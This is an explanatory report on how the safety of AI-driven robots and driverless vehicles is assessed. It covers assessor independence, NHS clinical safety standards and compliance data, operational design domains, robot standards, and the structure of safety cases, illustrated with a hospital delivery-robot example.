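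According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website (央广网), Chinese experts want to combine companies' self-assessment with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. This could reserve the most expensive checks for the most dangerous products. But a company that grades the risk of its own product has a reason to choose a low grade, and voluntary guidance doesn't give anyone the power to correct it. A more formal method may follow, as China Briefing reports that in July 2026 TC260 published a draft national standard on classifying and grading AI applications.

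Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of China's internet regulator, also says in the China National Radio (央广网) report that China still needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components. A rule requiring third-party verification would achieve little until somebody can do this testing.

### How independent the assessor must be

Engineers had rules about who may assess a system's safety long before they had to assess learned components. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, sets a minimum level of independence for safety assessors. The level rises with the worst harm a failure could cause. It can also rise if the design or technology is new or complex, or if the developer has little experience with similar designs.

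| Worst consequence of a failure | Minimum assessor for a familiar design | Minimum assessor for a new or complex design |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person | Independent department |
| Several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

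A hospital robot that could knock over a frail patient belongs in the second row. Because its learned component makes the design new and complex, someone from a separate department should assess it. A driverless minibus could kill several people in one crash, so an independent organisation would need to assess it.

Under the standard, an "independent organisation" can be part of the same large group if it has separate management and resources. Hitachi's "third-party organization" for quality checks could therefore satisfy the definition while remaining within the group. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, has a similar scale of independence. At its highest level, the assessor must be independent, in management, resources and authority over release, of the department that did the work. An employee of the same carmaker can meet that condition. UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases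 of driverless vehicles, also calls for independent assessment.

Independence alone is not enough, because an assessor who cannot follow the design is not much use.

### The clinician who signs for the NHS

Unusually, England's National Health Service (NHS) puts a clinician in charge of the clinical safety of health IT systems. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of these systems, and its companion, DCB0160, applies to the organisations that use them. Both require the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that this officer must be a senior clinician who is currently registered with a professional body, such as the General Medical Council, and has sufficient training in clinical safety and risk management.

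The officer is responsible for the process that leads to the clinical safety case. This can include running workshops to find hazards, judging whether the evidence shows that risks are under control, and reviewing the log of hazards, their possible effects on patients and what staff have done about them. The manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each hospital has to make its own assessment for its circumstances. The hospital with the delivery robots would record the blind corner by the lifts in that assessment.

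The standards apply to products that provide electronic information for health and social care, so it is uncertain whether they would cover those robots. A robot that carries only linen is probably not covered, but one that uses prescription records to take medicines to the right bed arguably is.

Professional registration gives the officer a personal stake in the documents they approve. Safehand (2025), a clinical safety consultancy, writes that requiring a registered clinician to approve them adds "a very personal sense of jeopardy". The consultancy also finds the standard ambiguous about who qualifies, because it asks for registration with a body "relevant to their training and experience".

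A medical registration does not show that someone can assess a machine-learning component. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, a survey by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), reports that clinical safety officers typically receive only 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it in online modules completed alone. In the researchers' experience, good officers understand both the technology and clinical work, and have the confidence to challenge senior managers during a purchase, but a short course is unlikely to provide that confidence.

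### How many NHS technologies had the documents

Oskrochi and colleagues examined whether NHS organisations follow the two standards. Nobody collects this information centrally, so they requested it under freedom of information law, which obliges public bodies to answer. In February and March 2025 they wrote to 239 organisations: 187 hospital and other provider trusts, 42 regional planning boards and 10 ambulance trusts. They asked how many digital health technologies each used and how many had a safety case from the manufacturer, the organisation itself, or both. They accepted replies until June.

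Of the 239 organisations, 204 replied, and 178 of these could say how many technologies they had. The total was 14,747 deployments. A product used by ten hospitals counts ten times, which is reasonable because each hospital should have its own assessment.

Fewer organisations could answer the questions about safety cases. Among deployments with usable data, 17.3% had both the manufacturer's and the user's documents, 8.7% had only the manufacturer's, 4.6% had only the user's, and 70.1% had neither. (The figures total slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organisations answered each question.) Thirteen organisations reported having both documents for all the technology they used, and 16 reported having both for none of it.

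In the median organisation, 25.6% of technologies had both documents, clearly above the pooled percentage, so organisations with many technologies must have done worse than those with few. Part of the difference may come from how organisations counted. One trust reported 1,115 technologies and others reported three, and some told the researchers that they counted only core clinical systems. A trust that lists only its best-documented systems will report a higher percentage than if it had listed everything it uses.

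The survey measured paperwork, and Oskrochi and colleagues are sometimes too quick to treat a missing document as a missing assessment. Some trusts may have done the assessment and lost the document. The survey could also overstate how many technologies were properly assessed, because the researchers did not check the quality of the safety cases that did exist. They know of staff who barely adapted a template or copied another organisation's document. The survey also covers all kinds of digital technology, so it gives no separate rate for AI.

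The missing documents matter more if the undocumented systems are dangerous. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that old systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. But a long record without complaints is weak evidence of safety if nobody was in a position to notice a fault, and the researchers cite cases in which faults stayed hidden for years. A coding error in QRISK2, a program that estimates the risk of heart disease, went undiscovered or uncorrected for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people.

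According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must still only "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, although Oskrochi and colleagues call them a legal requirement. Parliament has since provided for a stronger duty to comply, and from February 2026 made it possible to extend such a duty to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions to use these powers. The standard for manufacturers, which NHS England (2018) lists as active, therefore still carries only the weaker duty. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026.

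Focus groups for that review wanted the standards to remain mandatory, but thought that current ways of securing compliance were insufficient and that the standards did not deal with AI adequately. The shortage of clinical safety officers may be harder to fix than the wording of the standards. A follow-up analysis, described in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, found that NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time officers on average. The original survey found an average of 107 technologies per provider trust. If a full-time officer works 220 days a year, that leaves less than three working days a year for each technology, including new purchases, updates and incidents. The real figure is probably lower, because many officers have other duties too.

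The researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English health services, to enforce the standards. That would move the NHS away from a system in which each hospital in effect declares its own compliance, but it would not by itself increase the number of people who can assess robots.

### A supplier that inspects its own customers

A hospital without such people may want to rely on a certificate from elsewhere. A new source became available in June 2026. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) announced that ANAB, an American accreditation body, had accredited a laboratory run by the chipmaker NVIDIA. The laboratory's inspection programme is the first for the safety of physical AI that ANAB has accredited.

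Halos is NVIDIA's collection of safety-related hardware and software for driverless cars and robots. A robot company that builds Halos into its product can ask the lab to inspect the result. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, the customer first receives detailed checklists at a meeting. Inspectors then carry out a series of audits, provide a written list of open points after each one, and finally issue a report. Depending on the product, they look at functional safety, hazards that arise without a malfunction, cybersecurity and AI safety.

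The lab reviews designs and documents, and NVIDIA's description mentions no driving tests or trials with a finished robot. Some requirements come from published standards and others from NVIDIA's own safety manuals. A product that passes can be called "Halos Certified". That name could mislead a buyer, because NVIDIA says final certification by an outside agency is a separate assessment.

ANAB accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. The 2012 edition defines three types of inspection body. A Type A body is independent of everyone with an interest in the product, and cannot belong to a company that designs, makes, supplies or uses what it inspects. A Type B body is a separate part of a larger organisation and inspects only for that organisation, such as an oil company's own pipeline inspectors. A Type C body may belong to a company that designs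 or supplies the products it inspects, and may also inspect for others, provided the company keeps inspection separate from its other work.

Neither ANSI's announcement nor NVIDIA's description gives the lab's type. Type C looks most likely from the definitions. NVIDIA supplies part of what the lab inspects, which seems to rule out Type A, and the lab works for other companies, which rules out Type B. A buyer can ask for the accreditation certificate, which should show the type.

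There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. NVIDIA's engineers know better than anyone how a customer can connect a Halos component wrongly, and an outside laboratory might never get the same access to the design. Finding such an error early is cheaper than finding it after the robot is finished. ANAB has also examined the lab. Doug Leonard, ANAB's executive director, argues that safety evaluations are credible only if the evaluators can demonstrate competence and impartiality, and that accreditation lets them do so.

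On the other hand, NVIDIA earns money when its customers' products reach the market, so an inspector who refuses a certificate may delay a sale of NVIDIA's own chips. Accreditation can deal with this pressure, for example by separating inspectors from sales staff. It is much less suited to finding a technical error that everyone in the company shares. If one of NVIDIA's safety manuals contains a mistake, a robot company can follow the manual perfectly and pass, and the inspectors are the people least likely to doubt it.

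The lab's report is therefore useful evidence that a company has integrated Halos as NVIDIA intended, but weak evidence that the robot is safe in a hospital, which the lab doesn't claim to judge. The hospital would learn most from the full report, including the list of open points and how the robot's maker resolved them.

### Too few assessors, standards and documents

In principle, the hospital could hire its own assessor. Britain's technology department, DSIT, counted over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The market was worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and DSIT estimated that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. But companies that specialise in assessing other firms' AI make up a relatively small part of the market.

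The roadmap identifies a shortage of standards. The law firm Burges Salmon notes in its summary that it is unclear which standards assessors should apply, and that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) had not accredited the existing certifications for AI assurance. The hospital would therefore have no easy way to tell whether a certificate was reliable.

The government has rejected the obvious remedy, certifying the assessors, for now because the market is too young to "develop generalisable requirements to certify organisations", according to the roadmap quoted by Wiggin (2025). This is probably right, since a certification scheme needs some agreement about what good work looks like, and a premature one could give official approval to whichever methods were common in 2025.

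UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Like TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo, such a certificate would cover how a company runs its work, not whether a given robot stops in time.

Skilled assessors are also scarce. An assessor may need to know machine learning, law, ethics, data governance and technical standards, and British firms report difficulty finding candidates. Assessing a hospital robot may also require knowledge of mechanical engineering and clinical work. Few people could cover all of this, so in practice the hospital would need a team, which costs more and needs somebody to reconcile its members' conclusions.

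Even a good team may be unable to get the information it needs for an assessment. The developer may regard its training data, test failures and source code as trade secrets, and the hospital cannot pass on documents it never received. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that the AI Assurance Consortium, a group of professional and industry bodies that began work on these problems in June 2026, will spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics, describing the skills that different assessors need and working out what information they require from their clients. Until the consortium has listed that information, a hospital has to write its own list and put it in the contract before it buys the robots.

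## Deciding where a system may operate

A hospital that writes its own list of required information should start with the robots' operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the developer designed them for. Evidence about a robot or a driverless taxi applies only inside its ODD, so a vague ODD makes the rest of the assessment vague.

### Writing the conditions down

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) gives carmakers a common format for describing the conditions in which an automated vehicle may operate, known as its operational design domain (ODD). It sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery includes road types, junctions and temporary layouts at roadworks. Environmental conditions include rain, snow, dust, light and communication links. Dynamic elements are moving things, mainly other road users. For each condition, the developer states whether the ODD includes it, excludes it or includes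 it only in certain circumstances.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for driverless lorries that travel between logistics centres. Their operational design domain (ODD) includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. An engineer can check the road type on a map, but "heavy" needs a number before anyone can test it. ISO requires a testable definition with objective boundaries for this reason. California has a testable rule about place. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, driverless heavy lorries may not use local roads with a posted limit of 25 mph or less, except to reach their ODD, and a police officer can check the limit from the road sign.

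ISO 34503 is a standard for road vehicles, but its method works indoors. The hospital's version might look like this, with invented limits:

| Condition | Permitted | Not permitted | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Main corridors and lifts | Emergency department; ward for frail patients | Robot's position on the hospital map |
| Time | 06:00 to 22:00 | Night hours | Clock |
| Weather | Covered walkway to the laundry, if dry and above 3°C | The same walkway in rain or frost | Rain sensor and thermometer at the door |
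| People present | Up to six people within five metres | Larger groups; a moving bed in the same corridor | Robot's cameras and laser scanner |
| Infrastructure | Working wireless network and automatic doors | More than ten seconds without contact with the control room | Connection log |

Testers can turn each row into trials. For the limit on people, they would send a robot towards groups of five, six and seven and record what it does. ISO calls for tests outside the boundary as well as inside it, because a limit has no effect if the robot carries on as normal among 20 people.

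The ODD is narrower than the product's intended use, which for these robots is carrying linen, meals and medicines in hospitals. It also differs from the real conditions at the place of deployment, which ISO calls the "target operational domain", and from the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment, the "current operational domain". For example, the maker may have designed the robot for level floors, while this hospital has a ramp between its old and new wings. Where the site includes conditions outside the ODD, somebody has to keep the robot away from them or add other protection. The developer writes the ODD, but ISO expects a comparison with the customer's needs before deployment, and a buyer such as a city council can put its own version in the purchase contract. A hospital could do the same, and is more likely than the robot's maker to account for the ramp.

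### How 5% of the hours can carry most of the risk

Suppose that the robots cause one injuring contact per million hours in ordinary corridors and 100 per million in the emergency department, where people run, trolleys stand in the way and patients may be confused. The robots spend 5% of their time there. The overall rate per million hours is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95.

The emergency department accounts for 5 of the 5.95 injuries per million hours, or about 84%, although the robots spend only a twentieth of their time there. If the hospital excludes the department, the rate falls to 1 per million hours. With 20 robots running 16 hours a day, the hospital would then expect about one injury in ten years instead of about seven.

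The hospital's target works out at 10 per million, so the fleet meets it on average even with the emergency department included. An assessor who looked only at that average would approve the robots, although people in the emergency department would face ten times the target rate. Setting a target for each area would prevent this.

The average also depends on how the staff use the robots. If the department's share of the hours rose from 5% to 10%, the overall rate would be 10.9 per million, which misses the target even with no change in the software.

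The excluded department would still need linen and medicines, so porters would have to take over at the door, and they sometimes run into people too. The fall from 5.95 to 1 includes only injuries caused by robots, so the hospital should add any injuries caused by the porters' trolleys before it claims an improvement of that size.

### Noticing that the system has left

The exclusion also has to work in practice. If robots still spent 0.5% of their hours in the emergency department, the rate would be about 1.5 per million, 50% higher than the hospital had calculated. ISO 34503 does not cover how a system should monitor its own ODD, so the developer has to design the monitoring and the assessor has to judge it.

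Loba and colleagues break the problem into claims that need evidence. The vehicle has to measure each condition correctly, recognise when the measurements put it outside its ODD, and then carry out a safe response. In their example, the general argument template lacks the claim about the response, so the engineers have to add it for the lorries. This claim is easy to forget because detecting the danger seems like the hard part.

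A flood in April 2026 showed why it matters where a system is allowed to operate. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, but slowed down and drove on instead of stopping.

Location is the easiest condition for the hospital's robots to monitor. A robot can compare its position with the map, and the control room can sound an alarm if the robot crosses the boundary. A robot that has lost track of its position may also misjudge where the boundary is, so the hospital could fit a magnetic strip in the floor at the department's entrance that would make the robot stop whatever the map showed.

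Crowding is much harder to measure. The robot would probably count people with the same learned component it uses to avoid them. If that component misses half the people in a corridor, the robot is more likely to hit someone and more likely to classify the corridor as quiet enough to enter. A separate sensor, such as a counter above the door, would help more than a better threshold. Researchers are also trying general-purpose AI models as observers. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses models that process both images and text to describe driving scenes in categories from ISO 34503. Such a model could provide a second check, though it may well fail in the same bad light as the robot's own model.

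A robot can also be within every listed limit and still face conditions its training did not cover. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the limits engineers set for a whole system do not always match the limits of the data used to train its learned parts. For example, at seven on a winter morning, low sun on a polished floor may look unlike anything in the training images, even though the place, the hour and the number of people are all within bounds.

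Once a vehicle detects that it has left its ODD, it should perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre" to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop in a suitable place. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research in which the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stopped affected how safely a fault ended. It also describes systems that detect an approaching limit and reduce their performance before they reach it. A hospital robot, for example, could slow down as a corridor fills. If it ended up in the emergency department, it should probably back out the way it came if the way is clear, or pull in against a wall and call a porter, rather than stop in the doorway.

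If the robot depends on a remote operator for this, wireless coverage also limits where it may operate. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) warns that patchy coverage can split the area where remote driving is possible into "ODD-Islands". A lift with no signal would be a gap between two such islands, and the control room could not help a robot stuck inside it.

Operating boundaries can also change within minutes. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that under the state's 2026 rules, emergency officials can order a company to clear its driverless cars from an area, or keep them out, within two minutes. A hospital needs an equivalent command for a fire or a major accident, and someone on every shift authorized to give it.

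### Four controls at approval

Favarò and colleagues describe four ways in which Waymo's Safety Board can limit the harm that a newly approved version might do.

The Board first decides which new or changed conditions, such as denser fog, are in scope. If the evidence for driving in dense fog is weak, Waymo can release the version with dense fog out of scope and add that condition later.

The company then introduces the version in phases, across the fleet and in each area, and watches whether the cars perform as predicted. Suppose a fault appears once in 50,000 miles, and each car drives 100 miles a day. In a first group of 100 cars, the fault would appear about once every five days. In a fleet of 4,000, it would appear about eight times on the first day. Starting with a small group gives staff time to react, but only to fairly common faults. A fault that appears once in 20 million miles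 would take more than five years, on average, to appear in those 100 cars.

The third control is a maximum mileage for the fleet. If the rate of injury per mile is constant, halving the mileage halves the number of injuries. The maximum therefore limits the total harm if the prediction was wrong, but it doesn't make any individual journey safer.

Finally, Waymo divides the permitted mileage among cities. The system has one ODD, but Favarò and colleagues note that conditions within it vary from place to place, so two cities can get different amounts of rain within the same permitted range. As an invented example, suppose the cars have one crash per million miles in dry weather and five in heavy rain, and that heavy rain falls on 2% of the miles in one city and 20% in another. The cities would then have 1.08 and 1.80 crashes per million miles. Ten million miles split equally would produce about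 14 crashes, while eight million in the drier city and two million in the wetter one would produce about 12. The reduction is modest, and the risk per mile in the wetter city stays the same. Dividing the mileage probably matters more when nobody yet knows how the cars cope with heavy rain, because it keeps most of the driving where the evidence is better.

These controls make it harder to treat approval as a single decision. Before November 2026, for example, Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo has not published its mileage limits.

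California's regulator can also restrict a fleet's size, and where, how fast and in what weather it operates, when public safety requires it, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company that applies to deploy driverless cars must also certify at least 50,000 test miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". Requiring tests across the whole domain is sensible, but 50,000 miles is too few to include much driving in rare conditions. If 1% of those miles are in fog, the company has tested its cars for only 500 miles in fog.

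A hospital could easily adopt all four controls. It might start with two robots in one wing, exclude the walkway to the laundry until spring, cap the robots' weekly hours, and schedule most of those hours on the quietest floors.

### Why approving a robot doesn't approve its job

Factories have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as a machine, and Part 2 covers the application, including the tool on the end of the arm, the object it handles, the surrounding equipment and the task.

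The division makes sense because an arm has few definite hazards until it is given a task. An arm that moves slowly and stops on contact may be harmless while it packs sponges. If a factory fits the same arm with a blade or uses it to lift sheets of glass, contact that would barely have bruised someone can cut them badly. The 2025 edition therefore replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because only a particular use of a robot can be safe around people.

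TÜV Rheinland, which sells such assessments, likewise stresses that robots rarely stand alone and that risks arise when a customer integrates them into a production line. The newest part of the American standard for industrial mobile robots, from 2026, sets out the user's responsibilities in the specific operating environment, according to ANSI. The factory that runs the robot therefore has its own duties, much as an NHS hospital does.

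To assess an application, the assessor has to know what the robot will do. This was a reasonable expectation for an arm that welded the same door 800 times a day, but a robot that accepts spoken instructions may get a new task every few minutes, and nobody can assess each one in advance. Its owner would have to limit the kinds of task it may do, the objects it may handle and the force it may use. These limits amount to an operational design domain (ODD) for the robot's work as well as for its surroundings.

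### Self-balancing robots at work, at home and in public

Cutting the power is the standard emergency response, and it makes most industrial robots safer. But humanoid robots and other machines that balance actively may fall over when they lose power, which is especially dangerous if the machine is heavy and someone is standing beside it.

Existing standards do not fully cover self-balancing robots in industrial settings. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and that ISO 13482, for personal care and other service robots, does not deal with industrial settings. ISO 25785-1 should fill part of this gap by setting safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels and with or without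 arms.

ISO limits the draft to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. The draft excludes robots in non-industrial environments, such as household, medical and rehabilitation robots. It also leaves out robots that an operator steers throughout, robots that people ride or wear, and hazards from extreme climates, explosive atmospheres, nuclear sites and specific hygiene requirements. Part 1 covers the robots themselves, and Part 2 will cover their integration into applications, so Part 1 alone will not be enough to determine whether a humanoid is safe at a given workstation.

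By June 2026, ISO 25785-1 had reached the committee draft stage, at which national experts comment on the text. European standards bodies began work on adopting it in January 2026, according to DIN's *Robotics*. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that a guide had looked at five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots and found none published. Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would end in mid-2028. Novanta takes part in the working group, so it should know the plan, but standards often run late. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, so makers of humanoids will probably have to comply with it for at least 18 months without this standard.

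For homes and public places, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482, which covers service robots in personal and commercial use. A new edition was in its final approval phase in June 2026. ISO says the new edition takes account of physical contact between robots and people. That suits a delivery robot on wheels, but it is less clear how well the standard will suit a machine that can topple. In the slides *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather argues that existing standards overlook dynamic stability, contact with untrained people and the emotional influence of a humanlike machine.

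The limits that protect factory workers are hard to apply in homes. A factory can train everyone who comes near a robot and keep everyone else out. In an early draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots, ISO acknowledges that people of any age or ability may use a service robot. The operational design domain (ODD) for a home robot therefore cannot be limited to trained adults. It has to allow for toddlers, dogs, stairs and furniture that gets moved, and usually no one is on duty to notice when the robot is operating outside it.

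The hospital's basement laundry is closed to visitors, so it could count as an industrial environment, but the corridor upstairs could not. A humanoid that met ISO 25785-1 in the laundry would need a different justification for operating in the corridor.

Manufacturers are developing humanoid robots before key standards for them are ready. China has developed more than 400 humanoid models and wants the capacity to deploy robots by the ten thousand, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft plan in that report would produce the standards by 2028.

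### Conditions that nobody imagined

A boundary covers only the conditions that the people who set it anticipated. If a patient's oxygen tube trails across the corridor floor, the robot may still be in a permitted place at a permitted hour, with three people nearby and a perfect network connection, so none of the limits in the table would make it stop.

Researchers largely accept this objection. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can list every driving situation, and argues that simple tree-like lists do not capture how conditions relate to one another. For example, a wet floor and low sun may each be harmless, but together they can produce glare that blinds a camera. Ten conditions with three levels each give 59,049 combinations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that any model of an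 ODD is an approximation, so some of the area inside the boundary will lack adequate coverage. ISO also does not expect any practical definition to be exhaustive.

It would help a little if the hospital treated every condition as forbidden unless the list permits it. The rule would then cover a snowdrift in the entrance hall even if nobody had listed snow. But a robot can refuse an unlisted condition only if it detects it, so the rule would not solve the problem of the tube.

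Waymo's trouble with roadworks on freeways shows a different weakness. Roadworks were foreseeable, and ISO 34503 has a heading for temporary road structures, but a car that relies on its own perception to find unplanned closures can miss them. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's remedy in June included better identification of planned construction zones and software to recognise them. The incursions continued in the autumn. In November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo took its cars off freeways altogether as an interim measure. A map can enforce that boundary reliably, but the restriction also rules out many journeys that would have been safe.

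The same events show that an ODD is more useful for withdrawing quickly from a known danger than for predicting an unknown one. After the flood in April, Waymo narrowed the permitted conditions for its whole fleet on the same day, using weather controls and map changes. The software fix for roadworks took longer. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May and began to resume it on 25 June.

Even so, a restriction imposed quickly tends to address the most recent unexpected problem. The April measures concerned faster roads, but in November several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

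The hospital should therefore keep a log of events inside the permitted area that were not on its list, starting with the oxygen tube. If new kinds of event still appear every week after three months, it has good reason to keep the fleet at two robots, even if the robots have hurt few people or none.

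## Written safety arguments and how well people review them

The hospital now has an injury target, a table of operating limits and a log of surprises such as the oxygen tube. A safety case joins records like these into an argument that others can check. It contains claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claims. Engineers also use the broader term "assurance case", which includes arguments about security and reliability.

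The reasoning matters because 40 test reports don't explain why a robot that passed the tests would be safe among patients. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, report that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of a case that size may have to dig out the argument before they can judge it, which safety engineers call "industrial archaeology".

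### A small safety case for the robot

Two notations are meant to make the argument easier to find. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the more common graphical form, the writer draws a tree with claims in rectangles, reasoning in parallelograms and evidence in circles. Other symbols mark context and assumptions, and a hollow diamond under a claim means that it is not yet fully supported. The claims-arguments-evidence form (CAE) has much the same elements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument in CAE as a rule that connects what people know to what they claim.

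Either notation could express this small case, in which all the figures are invented:

| Part of the case | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | In the main corridors and lifts, from 06:00 to 22:00, this version of the robot causes at most one injuring contact per 100,000 robot-hours | The three claims below |
| Boundary claim | The robot stays within the permitted places and hours | 500 attempts to send it across the boundary, all of which it refused |
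| Contact claim | The robot touches someone at most once per 2,000 hours | Supervised trials of 12,000 robot-hours, with three contacts |
| Injury claim | At most one contact in 50 injures anyone | Measurements of force on a dummy at full speed |

The argument multiplies two figures: 1/2,000 × 1/50 = 1/100,000. The boundary claim is necessary because both figures come from corridors and would mean little in the emergency department. A reviewer would need statistics to judge how much confidence 12,000 hours can justify, but can find other faults in this case without them.

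The dummy in the force tests stood upright like a healthy adult, but a patient leaning on a walking frame might fall after a push too light to leave a bruise. This possibility is a defeater, a reason to doubt a claim. In GSN, a rebutting defeater is a supported argument against the claim, while an undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. The walking frame example is undercutting because the measurements no longer support the injury claim, although nobody has shown that the claim is false. If one contact in 20 caused an injury, the rate would be one injury per 40,000 hours, two and a half times the target.

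The maker could answer the defeater by repeating the tests with a dummy leaning on a frame, finding a speed at which the push doesn't topple the dummy, and lowering the robot's limit to that speed. The hospital would then record that a very unsteady patient might still fall. Changing the robot is usually a more convincing answer than only adding a paragraph to the safety argument.

### The records behind the argument

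The hazard at the blind corner by the lifts shows which records a reviewer needs. The hazard log describes how the robot could hurt someone there, how badly, and what the staff have done about it. If the staff set a limit of 2 km/h near the corner, the description of the operational design domain must include that limit, and a test report must show whether the robot keeps to it, including any runs in which it didn't. The report must also identify the software version and the sensors so that reviewers know which robot it describes.

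Even if the robot moves at only 2 km/h, someone looking at a phone could walk into it. The hospital records this risk in its list of accepted residual risks, with its reasons for accepting it, and the entry is signed by a named person who has the authority to refuse. When the maker retrains the model, the change history should show which tests were repeated and which old results the hospital still relies on, and a missing entry is a serious gap.

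When teams keep separate records, they can also miss the same problem. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely at the US Defense Department, describes a safety board that approves a robot's mechanics while a security team tests its software for known weaknesses. Neither considers that a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously. The framework therefore puts everything under one top claim, that within its defined scope the system achieves its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. A robot that stops every few metres and delivers cold meals would not meet this claim, although it would meet the hospital's claim.

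### What UL 4600, AMLAS and Assurance 2.0 add

UL 4600 requires a safety case that covers the product's whole life, including maintenance. It lists topics the safety case must address and mistakes to avoid. It doesn't set a pass mark, so the company has to choose its own target and defend it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the standard also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. In their example, a car is supposed to keep one metre away from pedestrians, so frequent breaches warn the company before anyone is hurt. The hospital could use the contact claim in the same way. Its 20 robots complete 2,000 hours in just over six days, so a contact rate far above the claimed one would become obvious within weeks, whereas an injury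 rate of one in ten months would take years to check.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) comes from the University of York and covers only the learned component. It has six stages, each of which produces part of a safety argument. The developers establish what the component contributes to the safety of the whole system, then turn this into measurable requirements, such as detecting a person four metres away. They specify and check the data, train the model, test it on data they did not use in training, and check that it still performs well on the actual robot. The data stage is probably the most useful to a hospital, because that is when somebody should notice if the training set contains few examples of wheelchairs.

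In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) consider AMLAS laborious because its users do most of the work by hand. They also note that it focuses on development and offers less for models that change in service.

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed a method called Assurance 2.0 to make weak reasoning harder to hide. Each step in a case must do one of five things: make a vague claim specific, replace a claim with an equivalent one, split a claim into parts, calculate, or bring in evidence. A "side claim" explains why the step is valid. For the robot's multiplication, the side claim would be that the contacts in the force tests resemble those in the corridors. Someone who has to write this down has a fair chance of thinking of the walking frame.

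The method also has a stricter test for evidence. A result supports a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the robot stops in front of a standing dummy 200 times out of 200. A robot that recognises standing adults but misses people in wheelchairs would do the same, so the result barely helps distinguish a safe robot from that unsafe one.

Chen and his co-authors, from the University of Warwick and the British driverless-car company Wayve, applied Assurance 2.0 to "end-to-end" driving, in which learned software handles the task from sensor data to driving commands. To check that nothing was missing, they divided the case into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment, and then into steps of development. At each step, they consider six factors borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods,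 materials, measurement and environment. Considering people after deployment, for example, might remind the hospital to train its night porters. A full grid has an entry under every heading, but some of those entries may still be wrong.

The method that Lee and colleagues published in January 2026 addresses a different difficulty. Makers of modern AI often discover what a model can do only after training it, and a company that builds on someone else's model may find that it has changed without notice. The researchers classify the claims, arguments and evidence found in AI safety cases and offer reusable patterns for common problems. One pattern covers updates. Another covers systems for which there is no agreed right answer, so the safety case compares the system with current practice. The hospital could use this pattern to compare robots with porters, but Lee and colleagues caution that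 current practice has often never passed a formal safety assessment. Their case study is a system for evaluating government tenders, so it gives little indication of how well the method works for a machine that can knock somebody over.

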